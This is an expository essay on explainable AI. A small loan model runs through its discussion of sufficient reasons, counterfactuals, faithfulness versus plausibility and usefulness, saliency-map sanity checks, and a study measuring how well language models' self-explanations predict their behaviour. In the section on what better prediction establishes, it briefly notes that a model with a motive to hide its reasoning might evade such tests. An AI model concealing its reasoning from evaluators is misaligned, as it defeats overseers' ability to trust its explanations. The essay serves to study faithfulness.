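# Why an explanation query must be both faithful to the model and useful to people

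## What an explanation query is

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to score credit, read scans and estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The rules such a model follows come from a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit past examples, and a person who inspects those numbers usually learns little about why one applicant got a loan and another did not. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain such decisions. Its methods differ a great deal, but in most of them somebody asks a question about the model, a computer works out the answer, and a person acts on it.

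An explanation query is a question about a model, stated precisely enough for a computer to answer. The answer must meet two requirements, neither of which guarantees the other. It must be true of the model, which researchers call faithfulness. It must also be useful, meaning that it lets the person who receives it do some task correctly, such as contesting a refusal or catching a faulty model.

### A model small enough to check by hand

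Suppose that a bank's model takes three yes-or-no inputs about an applicant: a high income (I), a clean repayment record (D) and a guarantor (G), meaning another person who promises to repay the loan if the borrower fails to. The model approves when the applicant has both the income and the record, or when there is a guarantor:

f(I, D, G) = (I and D) or G

Three features describe each applicant: high income (I), a clean record (D) and a guarantor (G). Each is 1 for yes or 0 for no, so there are eight possible applicants. The model approves five of them, the four with a guarantor and the one without a guarantor who has both a high income and a clean record. We want to explain the decision for this last applicant, who has I = 1, D = 1 and G = 0.

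A model like this needs no explanation, since anyone can read it, which makes it a good example. A reader can check whether any explanation of it is true by going through the eight cases, which is infeasible for a neural network with thousands of inputs.

### From a question to a conclusion

The applicant asks why she got the loan. Four steps lie between her curiosity and what she ends up believing.

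1. The question in words: "Why did the bank approve me?"
2. The formal version. Someone, usually the designer of the explanation tool, swaps her question for an exact one, for instance: which is the smallest set of her inputs that forces an approval whatever the other inputs are?
3. The computed answer: {I = 1, D = 1}.
4. The reading. She may conclude that her income and record were enough and that she needed no guarantor, which is correct. She may also conclude that this bank never lends to people with a bad record, which is false, because a guarantor is enough for anyone.

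An explanation query is faithful if the answer computed from the formal version of the question is true of the model. It is useful if the formal version captures what the person asking wanted to know and she draws a correct conclusion from the answer. The false conclusion about bad records came from a correct answer, so checking the computation again would not have helped her.

### Two true answers to "why"

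A request for an explanation can be made formal in several ways. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an imagined journal that lets a model accept or reject papers. When a rejected author demands an explanation, the editor can give at least three. The first is that the model would have accepted the paper if it had a better motivation and two fewer formulas. The second is that the model rejects any paper with more than ten pages in a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else it contains. The third is that the model accepts one in twenty of the papers that cite nothing from the journal. All three can be true of the same model and the same paper. Barceló and colleagues use the term "explainability queries" for the exact questions that such explanations answer.

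The remark about pages and font gives a sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that fixes the model's output whatever the other inputs are. Formally, the values of an input x on a subset S of its features are a sufficient reason if the model gives the same output for every input that shares those values. The whole input is always a sufficient reason, so people ask for the smallest one. For the loan applicant, the model approves when I = 1 and D = 1, whether G is 0 or 1. Fixing the income alone fails, because the model refuses an applicant with a high income, a bad record and no guarantor. Fixing the record alone also fails, and adding G = 0 to either one does not help. The smallest sufficient reason is therefore {I = 1, D = 1}.

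The remark about motivation and formulas gives a counterfactual explanation, which is a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. Formally, the query is whether some input y differs from x in at most k places and gets a different output. For the loan applicant, k = 1 is enough, because the model refuses her if she loses either her high income (flipping I) or her clean record (flipping D). Adding a guarantor doesn't change the output.

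The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes the sufficient reason as an answer to "Why?" and the smallest change as an answer to "Why not?" or "How?". It also includes a theorem that relates the two. A reversing set, as the term is used here, is a set of inputs whose change can reverse the decision and from which no input can be dropped without losing that property. Every irreducible sufficient reason is an irreducible set that contains at least one input from each reversing set, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. This is because a guarantee of the outcome has to block every way of reversing it. In this example the reversing sets are {I} and {D}, so the sufficient reason must include both inputs, which gives {I, D}, the same answer as the case-by-case check.

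Yet the answers suit different people. A loan officer who has to justify the approval to an auditor wants the sufficient reason, since it shows that the missing guarantor does not matter. If the applicant expects a pay cut before the loan comes up for renewal, she wants the counterfactual explanation, since it shows that losing her high income would be enough by itself to lose the loan. She could not safely infer this from the sufficient reason. The fact that a clean record alone is not sufficient means only that the model rejects some applicant with a clean record, and in a larger model that applicant might differ from her in ways other than income. The editor's third remark also has a counterpart, a query that counts completions, which are the full inputs compatible with what one already knows. Somebody who knows only that she has a high income can ask how many of the four possible applicants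 with I = 1 succeed, and the answer is three.

None of these formal versions is the correct translation of "why". *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) cites a finding from psychology that people who ask for an explanation usually mean "Why P rather than Q?" and leave Q unspoken. In the paper's example, an image recognizer labels a picture an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. The colour blue is a good explanation for someone who wondered why the label was not "chickadee", but someone who wondered why it was not "jeans" would need to hear about the wings and beak. The loan example doesn't have this ambiguity, because the only alternative is refusal, yet "why" can still mean several different questions there.

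"Explainability query" remains a technical term in this logic-based work. Barceló and colleagues use it for yes-or-no and counting questions about what a model does on an input, and they compare classes of models by how hard the answers are to compute. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) apply the same queries to other classes. Marques-Silva uses the term more narrowly, for questions that go beyond computing one explanation, such as listing all explanations or deciding whether a sensitive input such as ethnicity occurs in any of them. (For the loan applicant, the guarantor occurs in none.) "Explanation query" is broader and covers any precisely stated question about a model whose computed answer is given to a person as an explanation, including questions answered with lists of scores, diagrams or sentences.

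### Explanations as statistics

A mean compresses a thousand incomes into one number. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, regard an explanation as the same sort of object, with a model in the place of the incomes. In their terms an explanation algorithm is a functional, which is a function that takes another function as an input:

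F(f, 𝒟, x) = (a₁, …, aₖ)

Here f is the model, 𝒟 is the probability distribution the data come from, and x is the input whose output needs explaining. The result is a vector of k numbers, short enough to show to a person. A counterfactual explanation fits this definition, since F can return the closest input to x that gets a different output. A model's error rate and the standard measures of fairness also fit, though few people would call them explanations. The definition is deliberately broad, so whoever proposes a statistic still has to show that it is faithful and useful.

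According to Bordt and colleagues, the statistic also needs an interpretation. A statistic has one if it formalizes an intuitive concept and the relation between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations qualify because everyone understands the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" It is equally clear that the answer concerns one applicant and may not carry over to the next. In the four-step picture, an interpretation is a sound link between the question in words and its formal version.

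Bordt and colleagues argue that feature attributions do not qualify as explanation queries. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. Two widely used tools, LIME and SHAP, produce them, SHAP by way of the Shapley values of game theory. The intuitive question is which features are important, but different methods return very different numbers for the same prediction, so they cannot all be formalizing the same concept. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computability, where several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent, which gave people good grounds to think that they had captured the intuitive idea.

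The loan model is a small example of this divergence. One rule scores an input 1 if changing it alone flips the applicant's decision, and 0 otherwise. Income and the record each score 1, and the guarantor scores 0. Another rule scores an input by the fraction of the four settings of the other two inputs in which changing it flips the decision. Income and the record now score 1/4 each, and the guarantor scores 3/4, moving from the least important input to the most important.

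Bordt and colleagues are right that the word "important" does not determine which of these rules to use. But their argument shows only that the methods do not all share one interpretation, and each may still have its own. Both rules have a clear meaning once it is spelled out. One measures whether the outcome for this applicant would change if this input alone changed, and the other measures how often this input decides the outcome across all possible applicants. Defenders of Shapley values can also reply that a short list of axioms singles those values out, which is a kind of reply that Bordt and colleagues accept in principle. The dispute is then about whether the axioms express what anybody wanted to know. On either view, the remedy is to ask which specific questions something answers instead of whether it counts as an explanation, as Bordt and colleagues recommend.

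People can misread a quantity even when it has a definite meaning. The p-value, for example, is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true, but scientists regularly mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

### Which inputs count as possible

The distribution 𝒟 in the formula is part of the question because a sufficient reason must hold "whatever the other inputs are", and somebody has to decide which other inputs to consider. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) give the example of a classifier that tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. Suppose that a few pixels are enough to determine the output for every real image of a 0 or a 1. If the query also allows the remaining pixels to show an unrelated digit or part of a cat, the output may change, and those few pixels are no longer a sufficient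 reason. The person asking probably didn't mean to include such images. Amir and colleagues therefore add to the query a test of whether an input belongs to the intended range, and they ignore every input that fails it.

Both answers for the loan applicant can change in this way. Suppose that everyone with a high income who applies to this bank also has a clean record, so the combination I = 1, D = 0 never occurs. Within that population, a high income alone is sufficient for approval. There is also only one smallest change instead of two, because losing only the clean record would give her the combination that never occurs. The model itself has not changed. Reporting that "income was enough" without naming the population leaves out part of the query, and a reader who applies the statement to all eight cases will be wrong about people with a high income and a bad record.

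### Where the two requirements come from

All these queries yield post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training for a model that was not built to be understood. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of simple tests. Even a readable model can need an explanation query. Marques-Silva examines a published tree for tic-tac-toe positions and follows one position down a path of five tests, where two of the five values are sufficient for the output. The path accurately records what the tree did, but a person who takes it as the reason for the output will wrongly think that the other three squares mattered.

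The problem hardly arose in this form in the 1970s. MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing blood infections, used rules that people had written by hand, and it could list the ones that had contributed to a diagnosis. A neural network has no such rules to list. Research on extracting rules from neural networks began in the late 1980s, according to the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), and both requirements appeared early. In 1995 Andrews and colleagues proposed judging extracted rules by their accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility, four measures that *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) later adopted. Fidelity measures faithfulness as the share of test examples on which the rules and the network give the same output, and comprehensibility is related to usefulness.

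In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* explicitly called for a description of a network that people could understand and that classified cases as the network did. Their algorithm, TREPAN, builds a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and shown in its place. The surrogate is a decision tree. Whenever TREPAN needs more evidence about where to split the data, it generates new inputs, runs the network on them and learns from the outputs. At each stage it expands the branch with the largest expected gain in fidelity, which it estimates as the fraction of cases that reach the branch multiplied by the fraction of those on which the tree and network disagree. The tree can have at most fifteen internal nodes.

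On four data sets, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7 to 95.9 percent of test cases. The trees were also small. For recognizing protein-coding regions in DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 internal nodes, compared with 155 for a standard algorithm that learned directly from the data. Craven and Shavlik could measure fidelity directly, but they acknowledged that comprehensibility was hard to measure and counted nodes and symbols instead. They did not have anyone read a tree and use it.

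Herman (2017) warns in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that asking people to judge explanations can bias research. Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the user's preferences and knowledge. People understand a model better and trust it more when it agrees with what they expect. If their expectations are wrong, a study that scores explanations by how users respond will eventually reward explanations that share their mistake. Researchers then copy the methods that scored best, and the bias spreads. This is an argument about incentives, which Herman did not test with users. In the loan example, a loan officer who believes that banks lend on income and record will find the surrogate "approve if I and D" natural. It agrees with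 the model on five of the eight possible applicants, and if only 4 in 100 real applicants bring a guarantor, its fidelity on the bank's own files is at least 96 percent.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, built on Herman's distinction using the now-common terms plausibility (how convincing an explanation seems to people) and faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process). They found that many papers on language processing conflated the two or didn't specify which one they were evaluating, and they asked researchers to define and test faithfulness separately. They warned that when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

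An explanation can also be plausible without being useful, although a satisfied user can look like evidence of both. The loan officer who finds "income and record" convincing will tell a person with a bad record and a willing guarantor not to apply, even though the model would have approved that person.

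## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

The loan officer's rule, "approve if I and D", agrees with the bank's model on at least 96 percent of real applications but on only five of the eight possible ones. Whether the rule is faithful depends on whether an explanation must correctly describe the model's outputs on the inputs people already have, its outputs on inputs somebody has changed, or the process inside the model that produces them.

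### Given inputs, changed inputs and process

Faithfulness on given inputs is the easiest to measure. If an explanation implies an output g(x) for every input x in some set X, its fidelity to the model f is:

fidelity(g, X) = (number of x in X with g(x) = f(x)) / (number of x in X)

Faithfulness on changed inputs uses the same formula, but X now contains inputs made by altering a given one. Fidelity on these inputs can differ greatly from fidelity on the original ones. For example, the officer's rule agrees with the model on all four possible applicants who have no guarantor. If each of them gains a guarantor and nothing else changes, the model approves all four, but the rule still refuses three, so its fidelity falls from 1 to 1/4. An applicant who wants to know what to change before she reapplies needs faithfulness on changed inputs, because the application she is considering doesn't exist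 yet.

Faithfulness to the process is a different matter, since it concerns the steps by which the model reaches an output. Two programs can compute the loan model by different steps:

- Program A first checks for a guarantor. If there is one, it approves and stops. Otherwise it approves only if I = 1 and D = 1.
- Program B gives one point for a high income, one for a clean record and two for a guarantor. It approves anyone with at least two points.

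Both programs approve the same five applicants and refuse the same three. Suppose a man with a low income, a bad record and a guarantor gets his loan, and the bank tells him that the program never read his income. This is true of program A, which stopped at the guarantor, but false of program B, which read his income and added zero. Comparing outputs cannot reveal the difference, because the two programs give the same output for every input. An explanation can therefore be perfectly faithful on given and changed inputs and still be false of the process.

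For many purposes this is harmless. It matters to a lawyer who wants to know whether the bank consulted a particular piece of information, and to an engineer who has to predict what happens when the income database fails. (Program A goes on approving people with guarantors, and program B stops working for everyone.)

Jacovi and Goldberg found that much research on faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Programs A and B are a counterexample. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. This rule would reject a method that correctly described the early stop in program A and the addition in program B. Jacovi and Goldberg stated the assumption so that others could debate it, and they did not defend it.

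Checking an explanation of the process requires intervening inside the model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers who study the internal mechanisms of networks do this. They regard a method as faithful if the parts it picks out cause the behaviour, and they confirm this by altering those parts or the inputs. In program B, if we overwrite the stored total with 0 just before the last step, the program refuses even an applicant with a guarantor. We can't run this test on program A because it has no stored total.

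Neural networks are harder to explain by altering their internal features, and Lee and colleagues list three reasons. Altering one feature often changes several behaviours at once. The same alteration can have different effects on similar inputs. Several features may also influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which of them is the cause. They illustrate the ambiguity with a system that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in its training data all the men are doctors and all the doctors are men. A neuron that makes the system choose the masculine "el" might respond to doctors or to men, and the system is biased in the first case but not the second. Altering the neuron on sentences like those in the training data cannot show which it responds to, because the doctors and the men in those sentences are the same people.

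An explanation can be false even when it is based on a number the model actually uses. Some networks combine their intermediate results into a sum weighted by attention weights, and researchers have often read these weights as showing how much each word mattered. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) points out that in the older networks that made this reading popular, earlier parts of the network may have mixed information from several words into each intermediate result before the weights apply. So although a weight accurately records how much one intermediate result counted, it may not show how much the word at that position counted.

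### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg consider strict faithfulness a "unicorn" that nobody is likely to find. In their view, an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means that it will not match that reasoning on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that the literature was full of such refutations of various methods and thought that more would achieve little. They asked instead for measures of how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or within a particular region of inputs, so that people could call an explanation faithful enough for a given use.

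The argument works for explanations that stand in for a whole model, as the officer's rule does, but it is too sweeping for explanations that make a narrow claim. The sufficient reason {I = 1, D = 1} leaves out everything about guarantors, yet no applicant contradicts it, so an explanation can lose information without being wrong. Faithfulness becomes a matter of degree when an explanation is wrong about some of the inputs it covers, or when the computation only estimates the answer to the query.

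When faithfulness comes in degrees, the degree also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. The officer's rule is far more faithful on the bank's files than on applicants with guarantors, so anyone who reports a fidelity figure should also name the set of inputs.

### Why plausibility is no evidence

Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. People can only judge whether it matches their own idea of how to do the task. Scoring an explanation against reasons that human annotators have marked as correct has the same problem. A model may make a mistake for a bad reason, and a faithful explanation has to include that reason.

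Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and a heat map of the image highlights the grass. Either the mapping method has failed or the classifier does rely on the grass. If the map highlights the dog instead, the classifier may rely on the dog, or it may rely on the grass and the map is wrong. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) set out these combinations and warn that a viewer who judges by appearances may lose trust in a sound model or, worse, gain trust in a flawed one.

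An explanation can also help users perform better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept correct answers more often and do better at their task. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided, though they appear to show this. They only indicate whether its answer is correct.

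Researchers have therefore looked for tests of faithfulness that don't rely on human approval. One test replaces the model, another alters the input, and a third measures how well an observer can predict the model's behavior.

### Randomizing the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which are heat maps that mark the pixels a classifier supposedly relied on. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a map that explains what the network has learned should change when those weights are destroyed. They replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, from output to input, and drew a new map at each stage. They compared each new map with the original by several measures, including rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. In a second test, they trained a network on images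 with shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of the wrong labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Randomizing parts of the network substantially changed maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and maps from a method called GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same picture of a bird however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared such pictures with the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model, and found them strikingly similar.

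Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input, pass or fail depending on how one compares the maps. The bird was still visible in the maps after several rounds of randomization, and the maps also stayed similar by rank correlation when the signs were ignored, that is, whether a pixel counted for or against the label. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random.

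For the loan model, the test catches only an explanation tool that answers "income and record" whatever model the bank installs. A tool that always named exactly the inputs that don't matter would still pass, because its answers would change with the model.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that a method can also fail the randomization test because of the images used. The standard test images contain one centred object and little else. Even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object, in which case the maps before and after randomization will agree because there is only one thing to highlight. In one of the tasks they designed to avoid this problem, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from a fixed group of classes that included espresso. Guided Backpropagation now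 highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so it passed. Yona and Greenfeld did not dispute that a map should depend on the model, but they worried that, with better tasks, the test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) accepts that failures depend on the combination of method, network and task. The original pattern still has some support. In a re-run reported in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that leaves the gradients unmodified during backpropagation responded to the randomization.

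Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further problems. The first is that a method that scattered its scores at random would get an excellent result, because they proved that a standard measure of similarity between images is lowest, within the class of maps they considered, when the maps are statistically unrelated. The second is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network as it was. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. In one common type of network, where some connections carry signals past a layer unchanged, they found a clear correlation between the outputs before and after they randomized a layer, so a faithful map of such a network should not change very much.

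The randomization test is still used, sometimes to support stronger conclusions than it can justify. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats the low similarity of maps after randomization as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. A faithful map would give low similarity, but so would noise.

### Deleting or keeping the named features

A more direct approach is to take an explanation at its word. If it names the features that mattered, then removing them should change the output, and keeping only them should preserve it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures built on this idea, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and credit them to Yu and colleagues and to DeYoung and colleagues. Write p(x) for the probability that the model, on input x, gives to the answer it originally chose. Let r be the features that the explanation names and x∖r the input without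 them. Then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the named features lowers the model's confidence. It also has low sufficiency, because sufficiency measures how much the model's confidence drops when it is given only those features.

In the loan example, p is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and removing a feature means setting it to 0. The table gives both measures for the applicant from the first section, who has a high income and a clean record, before and after she finds a guarantor.

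| Features named | Comprehensiveness, no guarantor | Sufficiency, no guarantor | Comprehensiveness, with guarantor | Sufficiency, with guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I, G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I, D, G | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When there is no guarantor, the pair {I, D} correctly gets the best possible scores. Income alone also gets a perfect comprehensiveness score, and only the sufficiency column shows that it is incomplete. Naming all three features scores perfectly too, so the measures can fairly compare only explanations of equal length.

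In the columns with the guarantor, she has two independent routes to approval, so either {G} or {I, D} would be a true explanation of why she got the loan. Both score 0 for comprehensiveness, since removing one route leaves the other open. The best-scoring pair is {I, G}, because removing it blocks both routes, although neither route needs both features. As Jacovi and Goldberg note, tests of this kind assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. An "or" in the model is enough to break that assumption.

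Both measures are arithmetically sound, but they correspond to different queries. Comprehensiveness gives a high score to a set of features whose removal reverses the decision, so it is a rough version of the counterfactual query. Sufficiency gives a high score to a set that secures the decision, so it is a rough version of the sufficient reason. It is only rough because the set is tested with one value for each missing feature, whereas a sufficient reason has to hold for every possible value. An explanation meant to answer one of these queries may therefore score poorly on the measure for the other.

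The main objection to these measures is that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the network's training data. Deleting half the words of a sentence leaves a string that nobody would write, and covering part of a photograph with grey makes it look unnatural. When the network's confidence drops, the cause may be the loss of an important feature or the strangeness of the altered input, and the measures cannot separate the two. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that such tests tend to produce "outlier-like images". In their own experiments they replaced each patch with a blurred copy of itself, which stays closer to a natural photograph.

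Blurring helps, but no replacement for a removed feature is neutral. In the table, setting a feature to 0 made it count against the applicant. If "removed" had meant 1, removing the first applicant's income and record would have changed nothing, and the true explanation {I, D} would have scored 0 for comprehensiveness. The choice of replacement also brings back the question of which inputs count as possible, since removing a feature may create an applicant who never occurs, and we may learn little about real decisions from the model's output for her.

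### Predicting the model on related inputs

Deletion tests need an explanation that picks out features of the input. A self-explanation, a language model's own account of why it gave an answer, often does more, for example by stating a principle or describing how one consideration outweighed another. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reading such an account makes someone better at predicting what the model will do in similar cases, as it should if the account is faithful.

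They use seven data sets, on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income, employees who leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas involving traffic. They turn each case into a short description with a yes-or-no question. The model under test, which they call the reference model, answers the question and explains its answer. They then choose a second case from the same data set that differs from the first in at most two features, so both cases are realistic and nothing has to be deleted. They give another language model, the predictor, both cases and the reference model's answer to the first. The predictor predicts how the reference model will answer the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. Finally, the reference model answers the second case, and they compare both predictions with its answer.

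The score is the Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG. With Acc for the share of correct guesses,

NSG = (Acc with explanation − Acc without explanation) / (1 − Acc without explanation)

The denominator is the largest possible gain in accuracy. For one model, Qwen 3 32B, the predictors were right 71.2 percent of the time without explanations and 81.4 percent with them. They gained 10.3 of a possible 28.8 percentage points, so the NSG is 35.6 percent. A score of 1 would mean that predictions were perfect with the explanations, 0 would mean that the explanations didn't help, and a negative score would mean that they made predictions worse.

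Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each data set, and averaged the scores over five predictors. Every model had a positive score, from 11.0 percent for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B, which is also small. GPT-5.2 scored 34.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 28.4 percent. This suggests that once models reach a modest level of ability, larger ones are not necessarily better at explaining themselves.

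The NSG varied widely across data sets, from 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas to 42.8 percent on diabetes. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent, so its explanations made the predictors markedly worse. Mayne and colleagues also counted "highly misleading" explanations, which led all five predictors to the wrong guess. Between 5.8 and 15.1 percent of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. One of these concerned a car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

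Some failures were unavoidable because a model that gives different answers to the same question cannot be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues measured this effect by running two of the models repeatedly and calculating the score of a predictor who always knew the most likely answer. This score was 77.8 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores for both models were around 35 percent, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

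Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations of its own answers are more helpful than another model's. They replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The predictors, which came from neither family, did slightly worse with the replacements. Across the five families tested, the advantage of self-explanations ranged from 1.7 percentage points of NSG for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

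The difference is consistent across model families, but small. For GPT-5, the score was 35.9 percent with self-explanations and 31.7 percent with explanations from outside models, and in every family the outside explanations gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The outside models had seen only one case and one answer from the reference model. Most of the predictors' gain must therefore have come from information that any capable model could produce by working out why somebody would give that answer.

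### What better prediction establishes

A positive NSG is good evidence that explanations are faithful, on average, when the questions are yes-or-no and the inputs change only slightly. The test also avoids the unnatural inputs that make deletion tests less reliable. Mayne and colleagues caution that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case, and that a model with a motive to hide its reasoning might behave differently.

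The test doesn't examine the model's internal process. Suppose a bank runs program A but gives its customers program B's points system as the explanation. Anyone who reads the explanation can predict every decision. Its NSG is 1, which Mayne and colleagues equate with perfect faithfulness, yet program A never adds up any points. An explanation that enables prediction can be a good theory of the model's behaviour without describing how the model works.

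The score also depends on the reader, so it partly mixes faithfulness with usefulness. A complete list of a network's weights describes the model accurately, but a predictor who can't interpret the list will predict no better with it, and the NSG will be 0. A low score may mean that the explanation is false or that this reader couldn't use it.

Mayne and colleagues' own figures show a milder case of this. The accuracies they report for each predictor imply an NSG of about 33 to 36 percent for the three weaker predictors and about 23 to 24 percent for the two stronger ones. The stronger predictors guessed better to begin with and seem to have gained less new information from the explanations, although they worked on a smaller sample. Faithfulness would not vary with the reader if it were purely a relation between an explanation and a model.

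All of these readers are language models, and without an explanation they expected the reference model to change its answer too often. When it kept the same answer, they wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases, and explanations cut this to between 12 and 20 percent. Mayne and colleagues count this correction as a benefit, and their main finding held when they tried other baselines. But part of the gain may arise simply because an explanation makes the first answer seem well reasoned, which would make a predictor more likely to expect the same answer again. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether they would gain as much.

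### Whether the measures agree

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations, covering faithfulness and other qualities, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They report no consensus on which to use. There is also no ground truth to calibrate the measures against, since that would require knowing the model's internal reasoning. Researchers can instead compare the measures with one another.

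Binder and colleagues found that two tests ranked explanation methods in opposite orders. In the test that randomizes the network, Guided Backpropagation did badly, and the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did better. When they covered up image regions in the order of importance each method assigned, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat both, so choosing a method by one test means rejecting the one that does best on the other. Their analysis explains much of the reversal, because gradients are noisy and randomization tests give noisy explanations better scores. This is a reason to trust the region-covering test more, though that test has its own weakness because it relies on partly covered images, which look unnatural.

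Part of the conflict comes from using "faithful" for several properties. Randomization tests whether a map depends on the learned weights at all, while covering regions of the image tests whether the marked pixels affect the output. A method could do well on one test and poorly on the other.

Studies disagree on whether larger models give more faithful self-explanations. According to Mayne and colleagues, Siegel and colleagues found that they do, Matton and colleagues found that their explanations are less faithful, and Parcalabescu and Frank had mixed results. These studies used different models and tasks as well as different measures, so the measures may not explain the disagreement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats the reliability of such measures as a research problem in itself and proposes a framework for testing those that score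 chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

Agreement can be much better within a single measure. Mayne and colleagues checked whether their five predictors ranked the 18 models in a similar order, using a coefficient that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The coefficient was 0.75, and 0.95 when they compared groups of four predictors. The ranking is therefore fairly stable, but this doesn't show that it reflects faithfulness. The predictors would also agree if the same persuasive style misled all five.

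## What it means for an explanation to be useful

An explanation's usefulness depends on the reader and the task, so a claim that an explanation is useful is incomplete unless both are specified. Mayne and colleagues found that the same kind of explanation helped some predictors more than others. An explanation that helps an applicant get a loan may not help an auditor find a fault in the model.

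### A reader, a task and a baseline

An explanation is useful to the extent that it helps a given kind of reader do a given task correctly. If e is the explanation, r the reader and t the task, then:

usefulness(e, r, t) = (success rate of r at t with e) − (success rate of r at t without e)

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) averages this difference over the people making the decisions and calls the result the "behavioral value of explanation".

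Suppose people must predict the loan model's decision for each of the eight possible applicants. The loan officer, who believes that the bank requires a high income and a clean record, gets five right. Telling him that {I = 1, D = 1} is a sufficient reason for approval doesn't change his score, because he already believed it. A trainee who thinks that an applicant also needs a guarantor gets four right, and the same statement raises her score to five. If we tell the officer instead that a guarantor is enough by itself, his score rises to eight. Both statements are true of the model, so faithfulness doesn't explain why only the second helps the officer.

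Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Position*. A heat map of a breast scan may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist has already found, but give no information about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next. A medical student who had missed the lesion might learn something from the same map.

When an explanation comes with a model's recommendation, the right baseline is people who get only the recommendation. A good recommendation improves decisions by itself, so a comparison with people who had no help would count that improvement as an effect of the explanation.

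### Plausible, satisfying, trusted and short explanations

The loan officer finds his own rule plausible, although it misleads him about guarantors. He may well think the correct statement, that a guarantor makes up for both a low income and a bad record, is wrong.

People can also be satisfied with an explanation that isn't useful to them. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a woman with a high income, a bad record and no guarantor, and the bank sends her a complete list of the information it used. She may be pleased with this openness, but she still doesn't know that a guarantor would get her the loan.

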